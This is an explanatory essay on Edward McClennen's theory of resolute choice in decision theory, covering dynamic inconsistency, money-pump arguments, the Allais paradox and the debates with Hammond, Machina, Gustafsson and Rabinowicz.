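# Resolute choice: McClennen's answer to dynamic inconsistency and money pumps

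## What is dynamic inconsistency, and how does it cost an agent money?

Resolute choice is an approach to planning in decision theory, the study of how an agent ought to choose given its preferences and beliefs. A resolute agent adopts the plan it judges best at the start and carries it out, even where it would have chosen differently without the plan. The idea comes from the philosopher Edward McClennen, who developed it in *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990). He was answering a family of arguments for expected utility theory, the standard account of rational preference under risk. Defenders of the theory argue that an agent whose preferences violate it can lose money through a series of choices that each look right to the agent at the time.

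The best known of these arguments is the money pump, which Donald Davidson, J. McKinsey and Patrick Suppes published in 1955. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) gives a version in which Alex prefers a computer of type A to one of type B, type B to type C, and type C to type A, and will pay a dollar each time to trade up to the one he prefers. Alex starts with a type C computer and $100. He pays a trader a dollar to swap the C for a B, another dollar to swap the B for an A, and a third to swap the A for a C. He now has a type C computer again but only $97, and the trader can repeat the cycle.

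Such preferences are less unreasonable than they seem. Someone might prefer a stimulating job to a duller one that pays slightly more, and prefer that one to a still duller job that again pays slightly more, yet prefer the dullest job to the most stimulating one because it pays much more. Alex could have lost less by looking ahead to all three offers, but later versions of the pump rearrange the offers so that an agent who looks ahead loses money too.

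Alex's preferences break one of the four axioms from which expected utility theory follows. An agent that obeys the theory has a utility function u over outcomes and ranks every gamble by its probability-weighted average: a gamble with outcomes o₁, o₂ and so on, at probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, is worth p₁u(o₁) + p₂u(o₂) + … The axioms, in plain words, are these:

- Completeness: of any two options, the agent prefers one or is exactly indifferent.
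- Transitivity: an agent that likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, likes X at least as much as Z. This is the axiom Alex breaks.
- Independence: a preference between two gambles survives when each is mixed, in the same proportion, with a third.
- Continuity: if the agent prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then some gamble between X and Z is better than Y and some other gamble between them is worse. Someone who would accept no chance of sudden death, however small, for a chance of a second candy bar breaks this one.

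The philosopher Johan Gustafsson, in *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), defends the first three axioms with money pumps and the fourth with something close to a money pump. He relies on two premises throughout. The first is that it is irrational to knowingly pay for what one could have kept for free. The second is that if some preferences would force an agent into irrationality in even one possible situation, those preferences are irrational in every situation, so it makes no difference that few people ever meet a trader like Alex's. The second premise is important because a reader who thinks preferences should be judged only by the situations an agent is likely to face can accept that the pump works and still see nothing wrong with Alex's preferences.

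### Changing tastes and steady ones

Alex trades without a plan, but McClennen was interested in agents that do plan, and he represented their problems as decision trees. In the chapter *Dynamic choice problems*, he describes a decision tree as a diagram of a series of choices and chance events, with square nodes for the agent's choices and circular nodes for chance events. Dynamic inconsistency is choosing, at a later node, against the plan one judged best at the start, even though nothing unforeseen has happened. Shefrin (2025), surveying economic work on the subject, names two forms of it. People repeatedly put off what they had planned to do. They also plan which risks they will accept, then change their minds as the chance events unfold.

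The first form comes from tastes that change with time. Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, considered a consumer who picks the best spending plan for a coming period and later departs from it, although everything has turned out as expected. Overvaluing the near future is enough to cause this. Suppose an agent values a reward at its size divided by one plus the number of days until it arrives. Offered either $60 in ten days or $100 in twelve, the agent values them at about 5.5 and 7.7 and plans to wait for the $100. On the tenth day, it values the $60 at 60 and the $100, still two days away, at about 33, so it takes the $60.

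Ulysses is the standard example from literature, and Schelling (1980) opened *The intimate contest for self-command* with Homer's passage about him. The Sirens' song will make Ulysses want to steer towards them, so if he wishes to hear it he must first have his crew tie him to the ship. In the economist Peter Hammond's example, which Lotito retells in *Dynamic inconsistency in choice and different models of dynamic choice*, a person has no such way to bind their later choices. They would most like to take an addictive drug while it is harmless and then stop, would next prefer never to start, and like addiction least. Once addicted, they will prefer to go on. Someone who ignores this starts and ends up addicted, while someone who foresees it never starts and gets the second-best outcome.

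McClennen was mainly concerned with the second form, in which tastes do not change. In the chapter *Connections*, he describes his problem as that of an agent that evaluates options in a way that does not fit expected utility theory. Such an agent can rank every gamble the same way on Monday and Friday and still drop its plan on Friday, because its preferences violate Independence.

### An urn and a fee

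The usual example of violating Independence comes from the economist Maurice Allais. Howard Raiffa turned it into a two-stage problem, which Lotito sets out. The agent draws one ball from an urn holding 89 orange balls and 11 white ones. If the ball is orange, the agent gets a prize known beforehand. If it is white, the agent chooses between A, $1 million for sure, and B, a 10/11 chance of $5 million and otherwise nothing. At 8.55 the agent must announce which it would take. It draws at 9.00 and, if the ball is white, chooses at 9.05.

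Suppose the orange prize is $1 million. Announcing A then gives the agent $1 million for certain, while announcing B gives a 10% chance of $5 million, an 89% chance of $1 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Most people prefer A. Now suppose the orange prize is nothing. Announcing A then gives an 11% chance of $1 million, while announcing B gives a 10% chance of $5 million, and most people prefer B. The reasoning is that a chance of nothing is a serious drawback when $1 million is certain, but one more percentage point of risk matters little when the agent will very probably get nothing anyway and the prize is five times as large.

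From here on the orange prize is nothing, and the agent has these two preferences: it prefers A to B in a straight choice, and it prefers a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. No utility function yields both. If the agent maximized expected utility, its preference for A would mean that

u($1M) > 10/11 u($5M) + 1/11 u($0).

Multiplying both sides by 0.11 and adding 0.89u($0) to each gives

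0.11u($1M) + 0.89u($0) > 0.10u($5M) + 0.90u($0),

so the agent would have to prefer the 11% chance of $1 million, and it does not. Put in terms of the axiom, the agent ranks A above B, but once each is mixed with the same 89% chance of nothing the ranking turns over. An agent that preferred B to A in the straight choice would be no better off if it shared the common answers to Allais's questions. With $1 million as the orange prize it would announce A and then, holding a white ball, want B.

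So at 8.55 the agent announces B, because B gives it the 10% chance of $5 million. At 9.05, holding a white ball, it faces a direct choice between A and B and prefers A. It has learned that the ball is white, but it had already allowed for that possibility when it announced B.

So far this has not cost the agent any money. A small change to the problem adds a payment and gives a tree with the structure of what Gustafsson calls the Independence Money Pump. The agent starts with a ticket that entitles it to B if the ball is white and to nothing if it is orange. At node 1, before the draw, it may pay $1,000 to lock the ticket in. If it declines, the draw takes place. With probability 11% the ball is white and the agent reaches node 2, where it holds B and may swap it for A at no charge. Otherwise it gets nothing. To compare the results ball by ball, suppose the white balls are numbered 1 to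 11, the agent cannot see the number until the end, and B pays out on every number except 11.

| Plan | 89 orange balls | White balls 1–10 | White ball 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decline the fee, keep B | $0 | $5,000,000 | $0 |
| Pay the fee | −$1,000 | $4,999,000 | −$1,000 |
| Decline the fee, swap B for A | $0 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |

At node 1 the agent ranks the three plans in the order of the table. It most prefers the 10% chance of $5 million with no fee, then the same chance with a $1,000 fee, and last the 11% chance of $1 million. The plan with the fee ranks second only if the fee is small enough. An agent that prefers one prospect to another should be willing to pay some amount to get it, and the example assumes that this agent would pay more than $1,000.

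A myopic agent treats each choice as if it were the only one. At node 1 it declines to pay $1,000 for a ticket it already holds, and at node 2 it swaps B for A. A naive agent compares all three plans at the start and chooses the best, which is to decline the fee and keep B. It doesn't ask whether it will keep B, and at node 2 it prefers A and swaps. The complaint against both agents is that they carry out the plan they ranked last, when they could have paid $1,000 to avoid it and would have been glad to. They are not careless with money in quite the way Alex was, since on white ball 11 the swap leaves them $1 million better off than keeping B would have.

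A sophisticated agent predicts its later choices by reasoning back from the end of the tree, which is called backward induction. It predicts that at node 2 it will prefer A to B and will swap, whatever it intends now. Declining the fee therefore leads to an 11% chance of $1 million. Paying leads to a 10% chance of $5 million, minus the $1,000 fee. The agent prefers the second option, so it pays. It is dynamically consistent, because it never adopts a plan that it will later drop. But the first two rows of the table show that, whichever ball is drawn, it ends up exactly $1,000 poorer than if it had declined the fee and kept B. Both of those moves were open to it, and whoever collects the fee gives up nothing in return.

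An expected-utility maximizer never pays in this tree. If it prefers A to B, it also prefers the 11% chance of $1 million to the 10% chance of $5 million, so it declines to pay and is content to swap B for A. If it prefers B, it declines to pay and keeps B.

In McClennen's own decision tree, it is the agent he calls myopic that suffers the sure loss. The dollar amounts come from an experiment by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, and Lotito works through the tree. The agent prefers $2,400 for sure to a 33/34 chance of $2,500, but prefers a 33% chance of $2,500 to a 34% chance of $2,400. At the first node, it can take a gamble that pays $2,401 with probability 34% and $1 otherwise, or it can go on. Going on gives it a 34% chance of reaching a second node, where it chooses between the sure $2,400 and the 33/34 chance of $2,500; otherwise it gets nothing. The myopic agent goes on, planning to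 try for the $2,500, but takes the $2,400 at the second node. It ends up with the same odds as the gamble it turned down and a dollar less in either event. The sophisticated agent foresees this and takes the gamble at the first node. It avoids the loss but gives up the 33% chance of $2,500 that it wanted most.

McClennen calls the agent in this example "myopic", but Gustafsson and other recent writers call an agent who adopts a plan and later abandons it, as this one does, "naive". Earlier writers often use the two words interchangeably. McClennen's myopic chooser ignores "anything that can be projected about the choices he will subsequently make" (quoted in Piper's *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume II*), which describes naive and myopic agents equally well. The difference seldom matters for the argument about Independence, because both agents make the same choices in the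 fee tree.

### The assumption at node 2

These losses require more than a violation of Independence. In the chapter *Reinterpreting dynamic consistency*, McClennen states that if an agent's evaluations violate Independence and it meets three further conditions, someone can construct a decision tree in which it will choose against its own plan. Two of these conditions concern how it values plans. It must rank plans by the gambles they lead to, and it must not care whether it carries out a plan step by step or settles the whole plan with a single choice at the start. The sophisticated agent avoids inconsistency by giving up the second of these. If a machine at node 1 could carry out an entire plan at the press of a button, that agent would press the button for declining the fee and keeping B, but it pays $1,000 when it has to make the choices itself.

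The third condition is separability, the principle that what is rational at a node depends only on what can still be reached from it. An agent that accepts separability treats node 2 as the beginning of a new tree. It ignores the 89 orange balls, the offer it refused and the plan it made at node 1. It compares only A and B, and it prefers A. The sophisticated agent relies on this principle when it predicts its own swap, and Gustafsson assumes it in all his pumps until he defends it against resolute choice. Others think an agent can do without it. Etchart (2002) argues that the usual arguments from broken Independence to dynamic inconsistency rest on particular assumptions, most of them unstated, and that an agent may reasonably drop them. Without separability, an agent that prefers A to B in a straight choice may not choose A at node 2, so the sophisticated agent loses its reason for paying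 the fee.

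## What is resolute choice, and why did McClennen think it rational?

Edward McClennen (1936–2013) was an American philosopher who taught at Washington University in St. Louis, Bowling Green State University, the London School of Economics and Syracuse University. He called himself a "maverick" in his field, according to Leiter Reports' *In Memoriam* (2013). "Prisoner's Dilemma and Resolute Choice" (1985) is an early statement of his idea. In a prisoner's dilemma, each of two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect. In *Constrained Maximization and Resolute Choice* (1988), McClennen argued that rational players who know each other to be rational should cooperate, because doing so advances each player's own interests.

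In his 1990 book, McClennen turned to a single agent choosing over time and treated the agent's earlier and later selves as parties that can cooperate in much the same way. In "Pragmatic Rationality and Rules" (1997), he added that an agent can defend a good plan both when making it and when acting on it. According to Piper's *McClennen on Resolute Choice*, his reason is that planning saves scarce resources that the agent values at both times.

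At node 1 of the fee tree, a resolute agent adopts the plan to decline the fee and keep B, which it ranks first, as the other agents do. If it reaches node 2, it keeps B because that is the plan, although it would have swapped if it had faced that offer without an earlier plan. So it gets the 10% chance of $5 million that it wanted at the start, without paying the fee.

The resolute agent always finishes ahead of the sophisticated agent by the amount of the fee. Its advantage over the naive agent is weaker, because the naive agent does better if white ball 11 is drawn. The advantage is that the resolute agent ends up taking the gamble that both it and the naive agent preferred at node 1.

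### Four conditions

McClennen's full analysis includes dynamic consistency as a fourth condition, alongside the three that lead an agent with Allais's preferences to choose against its own plan. Lotito states all four precisely in terms of which plans an agent judges acceptable, by whatever standard the agent uses.

- Simple reduction: where a single choice at the start settles everything, a plan is acceptable exactly when the gamble it leads to is acceptable.
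- Coincidence (in full, "normal-form/extensive-form coincidence"): a plan that takes several steps is acceptable exactly when it would be acceptable if the agent could settle it with one choice at the start.
- Dynamic consistency: at any node that an acceptable plan can lead to, the continuations the agent judges acceptable there are exactly the continuations of plans it judged acceptable at the start.
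- Separability: a continuation is acceptable at a node exactly when it would be acceptable in a new tree that began at that node.

Simple reduction and coincidence together amount to plan reduction, which requires the agent to judge every plan by the gamble it leads to, however many steps the plan takes.

The four conditions together imply Independence. Suppose an agent prefers gamble A to gamble B and faces a tree where chance moves first, giving it either some third prize or a choice between A and B. Simple reduction makes A the only acceptable option in a new tree that begins at that choice. Separability then makes A the only acceptable option at the same node in the larger tree. Dynamic consistency requires the agent to judge at the start that taking A is the only acceptable plan. Plan reduction then requires it to prefer A mixed with the third prize to B mixed with the third prize. The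 argument holds for any gambles, prize and probabilities, so the agent satisfies Independence.

McClennen proved that the conditions also yield Completeness and Transitivity, which he treated together as a single ordering principle. A tree without chance events in Verbeek's *Justifying Rational Choice* helps show why. An agent can take B at once, or go on and later choose between A and C. It would pick A from all three options, but C if only A and C were available. Plan reduction requires it to set out for A, but separability requires it to take C at the later choice, so it violates dynamic consistency.

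Someone who wants to keep Allais's preferences therefore has to drop at least one condition, and the agents differ in which one they drop.

| Agent | Condition given up | Choices in the fee tree |
|---|---|---|
| Naive | Dynamic consistency | Declines the fee, swaps B for A |
| Sophisticated | Coincidence | Pays the fee |
| Resolute | Separability | Declines the fee, keeps B |

When the sophisticated agent ranks the plans it expects to follow, it still ranks them by the gambles they lead to, so it gives up coincidence only in part.

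### The pragmatic argument

The table doesn't show which condition an agent ought to drop. To settle this, McClennen used a standard he called pragmatic foundationalism. On this view, a way of deliberating is rational if it serves the agent's ends, whatever those are, and an agent has reason to reject it if another way would serve them better. Defenders of money pumps already appeal to something like this standard when they condemn Alex's preferences because they lose him money, and McClennen applied it to separability as well.

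Verbeek adds one qualification to the standard. When chance affects the outcome, an agent's way of deliberating should be judged by what the agent could expect from it. An agent that turns down $1 for a 10% chance of $100 has not chosen badly just because it gets nothing. Similarly, a resolute agent that draws white ball 11 has been unlucky, but that alone is not an argument against being resolute.

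Verbeek then presents the case for resoluteness using the tree with A, B and C, where the agent ranks A first, B second and C last while all three are open. The naive agent sets out for A and ends up with C. The sophisticated agent foresees this and settles for B. Nothing outside the sophisticated agent stops it from reaching A. It can't reach A only because it accepts separability, so at the second node it will compare A and C as if it were meeting them for the first time. The resolute agent gives up separability, so it can set out for A and get it.

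That comparison uses the agent's ranking at the start. An agent who deliberated afresh later would rank the options differently, so McClennen had to explain why the later self should go along with the earlier one. He answered that the two selves can reach a "cooperative arrangement" that benefits both (phrase from the book, quoted in Jaffray, 2013, *Implementing Resolute Choice Under Uncertainty*).

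Piper illustrates this in *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume II* with Irene, who plans to diet. While planning, Irene values sticking to the diet at 5, having her dentist wire her jaw shut at 4, and giving up the diet at 1. When the time comes to eat less, she values sticking to it at 3, the wired jaw at 1, and giving up at 5. If Irene expects to give up, she will have her jaw wired. Both the earlier and the later Irene would rather she stuck to the diet than had her jaw wired, so both gain if she can be relied on to stick to it.

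In the fee tree, the fee corresponds to the wired jaw. At node 1 the agent would rather keep B for free than pay $1,000 to lock it in. At node 2 it would most like the sure million, but it would still rather have B for free than B minus $1,000. An agent that cannot trust itself to keep B pays the fee, and by its preferences at both nodes it ends up worse off than if it had kept B for free.

The economists Edi Karni and Zvi Safra, whose work Lotito reviews, modelled an agent that cannot rely on itself to follow its plans as a collection of players, one at each decision node. Each player chooses what is best for itself given what the later players will do, which results in sophisticated choice. Jaffray points out that the selves of one person can cooperate more easily than most players, because they share some interests and cannot hide their intentions from one another.

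This argument covers fewer cases than the one about A, B and C. It requires the earlier self to have some costly way of controlling the later one, so that both lose if they fail to cooperate. Without the fee, as in Raiffa's original version of the urn, the later self gains nothing by keeping B, so McClennen can appeal only to the ranking at the start. Even with the fee, the agent at node 2 has already declined it and could now swap without penalty, as critics of resolute choice have emphasized. Piper thinks resoluteness is justified even without such benefits, because a rational agent keeps its rankings consistent over time. McClennen resisted that conclusion and wanted to justify resoluteness by its practical advantage.

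### Commitment or changed preference

It is unclear what a resolute agent prefers at node 2. On one reading of the book, the agent still prefers A but keeps B because it is committed to its plan. Lotito describes resolute choice this way, as intentionally choosing what one "disprefers". On another reading, adopting the plan changes what the agent prefers. It would prefer A in a fresh choice, but having come by this route, it prefers to keep B.

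McClennen's 1988 paper supports the second reading. In a note, he states that a rational agent never acts against the preferences it has among actions at the time of choice, though it may act against its ranking of the outcomes considered apart from the path that led to them. He concedes that psychologists have documented many cases in which preferences shift irrationally with context, but holds that in some situations it is useful, and therefore rational, to have preferences that shift with context. Piper, discussing the later work, likewise credits him with the view that resoluteness calls for reason more than willpower.

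The formal conditions also fit this reading better. Dynamic consistency requires the agent to judge at node 2 that keeping B is acceptable, not just to keep it reluctantly. Both ideas appear in the book, though, and McClennen does not seem to have chosen firmly between them. In one note, which Piper quotes, he allows that an agent that never made a resolution, and so has no past commitment to honour, might be guided by what it would have resolved if it had thought about the matter in advance.

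How much McClennen has to defend depends on which reading we choose. If the agent prefers A but keeps B, McClennen needs to explain how a rational agent can choose against its own preference. If the agent prefers B, he doesn't need to explain this, but someone might ask why an earlier plan should change what the agent now prefers.

### Machina and Hammond

In 1989 the economist Mark Machina described an agent that behaves in almost the same way, but he gave plans no special role. He also rejected separability, which he called "consequentialism", because he thought that a risk the agent has run and escaped, or "consumed", can still affect what it wants next. When Machina's agent chooses between A and B at node 2, it knows that the ball is white but still includes the 89% chance of nothing in its calculation. It therefore compares an 11% chance of $1 million with a 10% chance of $5 million,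 just as it did at node 1, ranks them the same way and keeps B.

Lotito regards the two proposals as substantially equivalent, and they are in the fee tree. They differ when there is no past risk to take into account. Verbeek's tree involves no chance, so Machina's method gives an agent at the second node no reason to take A over C, whereas a plan does. They also differ when there is no plan, since an agent that reached node 2 without one would still keep B on Machina's account.

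Apart from the fee, Machina also objected that sophisticated agents may refuse free information because they foresee how they would react to it.

Peter Hammond took the opposite course and kept separability. In 1988 he argued that an agent should value acts only by their consequences. From these assumptions he derived Completeness, Transitivity and Independence, and, with Continuity added, expected utility. McClennen derived his own conditions by breaking Hammond's principle into parts. Hammond's *Prerationality as Avoiding Predictably Regrettable Consequences* (2022) restates the result in terms of regret. An agent's preferences pass his test only if they can explain its behaviour in every finite decision tree as avoiding consequences it could have predicted it would regret. He proves that preferences that violate Independence fail the test, and he names Machina's among them.

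Hammond takes his idea of regret from the statistician Leonard Savage, who had found that his own answers to Allais's questions violated Independence. Savage compared himself to a man buying a car for $2,134.56 who is tempted to add a radio because the total of $2,228.41 seems hardly any more. The man then realizes that if he already owned the car, he would never spend $93.85 on a radio. He sees his mistake by considering the radio by itself, and Savage thought that someone answering Allais's questions should likewise consider the choice between A and B by itself.

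The resolute agent makes that mistake only if a fresh comparison of A and B should settle what it does. In that case, keeping B is like buying the overpriced radio. But if the ranking at node 1 should settle it, the agent gets what it wanted and pays nothing extra. Hammond's framework assumes that the fresh comparison settles the choice, so his theorem shows what follows from separability but doesn't give a resolute agent much reason to accept it.

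Gul and Lantto (1990) took an intermediate position in *Betweenness Satisfying Preferences and Dynamic Choice*. They defended three requirements on behaviour in decision trees and showed that each is equivalent to an axiom called betweenness, which is weaker than Independence. Roughly, betweenness requires that a mixture of two gambles is never better than both or worse than both. How much of expected utility theory an agent must accept therefore depends on how strict a form of dynamic consistency it ought to satisfy.

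### Can an agent carry it out?

Experimenters have studied how people choose in such trees, but the kinds of chooser are hard to tell apart. In the fee tree, naive and resolute agents differ only at node 2, which they seldom reach. Even there, someone who keeps B may be resolute or may just prefer B to A. Lotito and John Hey tried to sort people into the three kinds in a 2009 experiment, which requires knowing what people would pick in a straight choice as well as what they do in the tree. Robin Cubitt, Chris Starmer and Robert Sugden had published an experiment in 1998 on preferences like those in McClennen's tree. According to Lotito, they could interpret some of their results as sophisticated choice, since a person who limits their own later options is acting as a sophisticated agent would.

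For a computer program that advises people on decisions, the difficulty lies in the calculation. The usual method for solving a decision tree is dynamic programming, which relies on backward induction. It suits an expected-utility maximizer because expected utility divides neatly among the branches. If a coin toss comes first, then the expected utility of a plan is

P(heads) × (expected utility after heads) + P(tails) × (expected utility after tails).

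Each term depends on only one branch, so the agent can find the best choice after heads without considering what it would do after tails.

Jaffray gives an example in which this fails. An urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion, and the agent dislikes betting at unknown odds. It can choose Up or Down, and a coin toss follows. The sums here are chosen for illustration:

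- Up: after heads, the agent bets $100 on red, or on black with a $2 bonus paid whatever happens. After tails, it bets $100 on red, or on yellow with the same bonus.
- Down: the agent gets $1 for certain, and another $100 if the result is heads and black or tails and yellow.

The chance of getting either heads and black or tails and yellow is exactly one in three, because the coin evens out the unknown proportion of black to yellow. At the start, then, the best plan is to go Up, bet on black after heads and bet on yellow after tails. But once the coin has landed, the odds of black and yellow are unknown again, and the agent prefers to bet on red. A sophisticated agent foresees that it would bet on red after going Up, which would give it a one-in-three chance of $100. It therefore chooses Down, which gives the same chance of $101, even though the plan it rejected pays a dollar more than Down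 in every case.

Suppose we replace the bet on yellow after tails with a second bet on black, and Down pays nothing. Betting on black after both tosses is then a bet at unknown odds, so an agent that dislikes unknown odds will plan to bet on red. Changing the options after tails has therefore changed the right choice after heads. Dynamic programming cannot account for this because it evaluates the choice after heads in isolation. A program could instead compare all the plans at the start, but the number of plans grows very fast, and 20 nodes with two options each can produce more than a million.

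Jaffray gets around this by looking for a plan that is undominated, meaning that no other plan does at least as well whatever happens and better in some case. His procedure starts by assigning several sets of positive weights to the possible events, as if they were probabilities. For each set, it finds the plan with the highest weighted gain. Ordinary dynamic programming can do this, since a weighted gain can be calculated branch by branch, as expected utility can. Every plan found this way is undominated. The procedure then works back through the smaller tree that these plans make up. At each node it picks the continuation that the agent's actual preferences favour there, but only from continuations that belong to one of the plans. When it reaches the start, it has a complete, undominated plan.

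This is a looser form of resoluteness than McClennen's agent shows in the fee tree. It protects the agent from paying for nothing, but it does not guarantee the plan the agent initially ranked first. Jaffray also considers a minimal commitment, under which each self avoids a move only if every plan containing it is dominated. In the fee tree, this rules out paying the fee but not swapping B for A. Swapping leaves the agent better off on white ball 11, so the agent swaps and ends up with the plan it ranked last. In other trees, selves that make only this commitment can still put together a dominated plan.

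Jaffray doubted that people's later selves would accept any sacrifice, however large, for the sake of an undominated plan. In a further version of the procedure, each self accepts a continuation only if it values it at most a fixed amount below the best one it could secure. With that limit, the self at node 2 would agree to keep B only if it valued B almost as highly as the sure million. The procedure can then fail, because every plan it has generated may require too large a sacrifice from at least one self.

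## Can it be rational to follow a plan one would now rather drop?

Foresight is enough to stop the simplest money pumps. Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, as Alex did with his computers, and starts with A. A trader offers to swap A for C, then C for B, and finally B for A−, which is A minus a small charge. Suppose the agent also prefers A− to B. If it knows about all three offers, it can foresee that it would accept the last one, so accepting the second would in effect mean giving up C for A−. It prefers C, so it accepts the first offer, refuses the second and pays nothing. In his 1990 book, McClennen accepted that sophisticated agents avoid the pump in this way. If foresight always worked, nobody would need resolute choice to defend cyclic preferences.

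Rabinowicz's *Money Pump with Foresight* showed that a sophisticated agent does pay if the trader repeats every offer the agent refuses. This result requires the agent to trust its own rationality even after it has chosen irrationally, and it is doubtful that the agent should. *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight* (Gustafsson and Rabinowicz 2020) avoided that assumption with a decision tree called the Upfront Money Pump. The agent again starts with A, and accepting any offer ends the trading.

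- Node 1: pay the charge to keep A, which leaves the agent with A−, or refuse.
- Node 2: swap A for B, or refuse.
- Node 3: swap A for C, or refuse and keep A.

A sophisticated agent reasons back from node 3, where it would take C. At node 2 it would take B, because it prefers B to C and refusing would lead to C. At node 1 it pays and ends up with A−, because it prefers A− to B and refusing would lead to B. It could have kept A for free by refusing all three offers.

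Each choice in this reasoning ends the trading, so the agent never has to predict what it would do after a mistake. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz prove the result by contradiction, starting from the assumption that refusing at node 1 is rational. The agent would then still be rational at node 2. If refusing there were also rational, it would reach node 3 and take C, but it prefers B to C, so it must take B at node 2. Since it prefers A− to B, refusing at node 1 was not rational. If the agent will always pay a cent more for the next option up in its cycle, it pays over a million dollars in a longer version of the tree.

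The agent ends up worse off here only because it looks ahead. A myopic agent refuses the first two offers, because it prefers A to both A− and B, and then swaps A for C at node 3. It finishes with C, which it prefers to A, and pays nothing.

A resolute agent can plan to refuse every offer and end up with A. But it first needs an acceptable plan, and it may have none if, for every option, it prefers some other. McClennen assumed that an agent always finds at least one option acceptable. Rabinowicz calls a cycle "vicious" if none of its options is acceptable, which leaves the agent with no plan to be resolute about. One rule that avoids this rejects an option only if some available alternative beats both that option and everything that option beats. The rule excludes A−, because A beats both A− and B, the only option that A− beats. A, B and C remain acceptable, so the agent may plan to keep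 A. It must then refuse C at node 3, although it strictly prefers C to A.

### Six accounts of the refusal

In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson finds six accounts of how an agent might do this, and he rejects them all. The most direct is that the agent still prefers C and refuses it anyway. Gustafsson considers this irrational, because the preference already accounts for everything the agent cares about. A defender can answer that the plan gives the agent A, whereas without it the agent would have ended up with A−. Gustafsson allows that this may be a good reason to adopt the plan at node 1. But at node 3 the agent can no longer end up with A−, so it is choosing between A and C, and it prefers C.

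On another account, adopting the plan changes the agent's preferences, so that by node 3 it prefers A. Refusing C is then easy, but Gustafsson thinks this concedes the argument. If an agent has to take on different preferences to keep its money, its original preferences still seem irrational.

McClennen's book contains both ideas, so the two objections put him in a dilemma. Either the agent acts against what it now prefers, or its preferences have changed and the change counts against the original ones. Thoma (2017), in *Advice for the Steady*, replies to both halves by arguing that choices should serve an agent's basic desires, and that preferences between whole outcomes matter only as far as they reflect those desires. An agent's preferences can then misrepresent what it wants, and it can be rational to act against them. Its desires may also permit several different rankings, in which case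 it could briefly adjust its preferences to avoid a loss and otherwise keep its cyclic preferences. This defence is not available to an agent that wants its dispositions to choose to remain stable. Either response would frustrate that desire, so the agent has a reason to give up its cyclic preferences.

The charge that the original preferences are irrational is the less convincing half of the objection. The planning agent still prefers C to A whenever it has made no plan, so it has not replaced its cycle with an ordinary ranking. The pump shows that an agent with cyclic preferences needs a plan to avoid being exploited, but a further argument is needed to conclude that nobody should have such preferences.

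Gustafsson also argues that if adopting a plan changes the agent's later preferences, then adopting it is an extra option at node 1, which the original tree does not include. Once we add that option, we can attach a cost to it high enough to deter the agent. Rabinowicz had already denied that adopting a plan is a separate move in the tree. He wrote that a resolute agent is "not a robot", since it faces a new decision at each node and could still depart from its plan. He did not discuss the cost, though it matters because Gustafsson needs only one possible situation in which the agent's preferences force it to pay.

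A third account is that the agent loses the ability to depart from its plan. Gustafsson objects that people who have made a plan can still drop it, and that this account also changes the tree. Rabinowicz's answer does not work here, since an agent that cannot deviate has no later decisions to make. A defender would do better to claim only that the agent can predict it will keep its plan. Rabinowicz has proposed a policy of this kind, "wise choice", in which an agent picks the best of the plans it expects to carry out if it adopts them. Someone with strong self-control can then choose resolutely, while someone without it chooses as a sophisticated agent would. This policy allows resolute choice but does not explain why refusing C is right.

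Perhaps the agent prefers C to A but also has a second-order preference for being steadfast, which outweighs the first preference. Gustafsson answers that if the agent cares about being steadfast, its ordinary preferences should already include this. A natural response is to include it by describing the outcomes more finely, so that at node 3 the agent compares "A, having kept the plan" with "C, having dropped it", and prefers the former. Gustafsson objects that merely having made a plan gives the agent no reason to keep it, and that the agent shouldn't care about having been pumped, since a lost chance to keep A for free is a sunk cost. He also points out that if we could describe outcomes as finely as we liked, we could make any series of choices look rational.

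Verbeek describes an agent for whom lost chances do seem to matter. It faces three gambles and has no idea how likely the three events are:

| Gamble | Event 1 | Event 2 | Event 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $5 | $2 | $10 |
| B | $10 | $5 | $1 |
| C | $0 | $10 | $4 |

The agent wants to minimize its greatest possible regret, where regret is the amount by which a gamble falls short of the best available one in the same event. Between A and B, the greatest regret is $5 for A and $9 for B, so the agent prefers A. Between B and C, it is $5 for B and $10 for C, so the agent prefers B. Between C and A, it is $6 for C and $8 for A, so the agent prefers C. The Upfront Money Pump exploits these cyclic preferences. When all three gambles are available, the greatest regret is $8 for A, $9 for B and $10 for C, so the agent chooses A.

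Verbeek argues that such an agent should still take B into account after turning it down, because regret concerns what the agent could have had. It should therefore keep A at node 3. Gustafsson would call B a sunk cost, but he would then be telling the agent what it may care about. He acknowledges that this goes beyond a purely formal theory of choice.

The last of the six accounts is less demanding, requiring the agent to keep its plan only as long as it does not prefer to drop it. This would not block the Upfront Money Pump, where the agent prefers to drop the plan, but it would block Gustafsson's separate money pump for Completeness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells the philosopher John Broome's example of Abraham, who can neither rank obeying God against saving Isaac nor regard them as equally good. He sets out to sacrifice Isaac but turns back at the foot of the mountain,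 having damaged his son's trust for nothing. Gustafsson cannot see what is irrational about dropping a plan that one does not prefer to keep. The philosopher Michael Bratman holds that there is a general rational pressure to keep a plan if nothing is wrong with it. Keeping his plan would have spared Abraham the wasted journey.

### Is resoluteness a requirement?

Rabinowicz thinks that resoluteness is desirable but that rationality does not require it. He holds that rationality in action is local rather than global, meaning that whether a decision is rational depends on the agent's beliefs and values at the time. An agent that can control its later choices should take that into account, but lacking such control does not make an agent irrational.

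He compares an agent over time to a family in which a wife and husband share their property and either can trade it. She prefers y to x and x to z, and he prefers z to y. A trader gets her to swap x for y, then him to swap y for z, then her to swap z for x, charging for each swap. The family has paid to get back what it started with, though neither spouse has cyclic preferences or has chosen badly. The family would do better if the spouses coordinated, but failing to coordinate does not make either of them irrational.

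If this is right, McClennen cannot call sophisticated agents irrational for lacking resolve, and Gustafsson cannot infer that an agent's preferences are irrational just because a trader can exploit the agent. However, the comparison with a family suits changing tastes better than cyclic preferences. The family loses money because two people disagree, but the agent in the Upfront Money Pump has the same preferences throughout, so its loss comes from those preferences and not from a conflict between its earlier and later selves.

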